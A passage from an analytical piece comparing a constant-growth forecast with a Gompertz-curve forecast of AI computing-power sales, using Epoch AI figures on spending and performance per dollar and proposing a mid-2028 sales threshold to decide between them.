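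On the first interpretation, sales grow 2.5-fold again next year. The second is easiest to calculate with the logarithm of growth, which is ln 6 = 1.79 for 2023 and ln 2.5 = 0.92 a year afterwards, or 2.29 in total over the two and a half years to mid-2026. To match these figures, the yearly logarithm on a Gompertz curve must shrink by about a third each year, giving 1.20 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 and 0.29 in the first half of 2026.

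| Period | Constant rate since 2024 | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| 2024 | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | 2.5-fold | 1.55-fold |
| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 2.5-fold | 1.34-fold |
| Ceiling | none | 3.7 times mid-2026 sales |

Both curves reproduce the two published growth rates exactly with two constants each, so neither fit nor BIC can distinguish them. The quarterly data contain some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but Epoch AI says it is not statistically significant. The slowing may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, goes on sale.

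Splitting growth into its causes gives more information. In Epoch AI's table of spending and performance, computing power sold grew 2.8-fold from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, faster than either curve gives for that year. Spending rose 56 percent, and performance per dollar rose 81 percent. The table leaves out some chips and measures performance slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. The jump in performance per dollar came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips taking over the market, so it is unlikely to happen every year.

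If performance per dollar improves at its average rate of 49 percent, the constant-rate forecast requires spending to grow by 68 percent next year, and the Gompertz forecast requires growth of only 4 percent. Such a small increase seems unlikely while demand exceeds supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. If spending grew by another 56 percent, sales of computing power would grow about 2.3-fold, much closer to the constant-rate forecast than to the Gompertz forecast. That would show that growth was slowing less than this Gompertz curve implies, but not that its rate was constant.

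One year of data would barely separate the two forecasts. If each quarterly total has an independent error of 25 percent, the error in the growth between two quarters is about 35 percent, and the forecasts for mid-2027 differ by only 1.4 times that error. By mid-2028, the constant rate gives 6.3 times the mid-2026 sales and the Gompertz curve gives 2.1 times, a difference of about three times the error. Two years of data should also cover more of the cycle between chip generations.

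A reasonable rule would therefore be to reject the Gompertz curve if sales in mid-2028 are more than 3.6 times their mid-2026 level, and the constant rate if they are less. That threshold is the midpoint between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. A result near it would favor neither forecast and suggest that the growth rate is declining more slowly than in the Gompertz curve fitted here. A war that closed the main chip factories would excuse a miss in either direction, but the launch of Rubin would not, because Nvidia introduced new generations of chips throughout the record.
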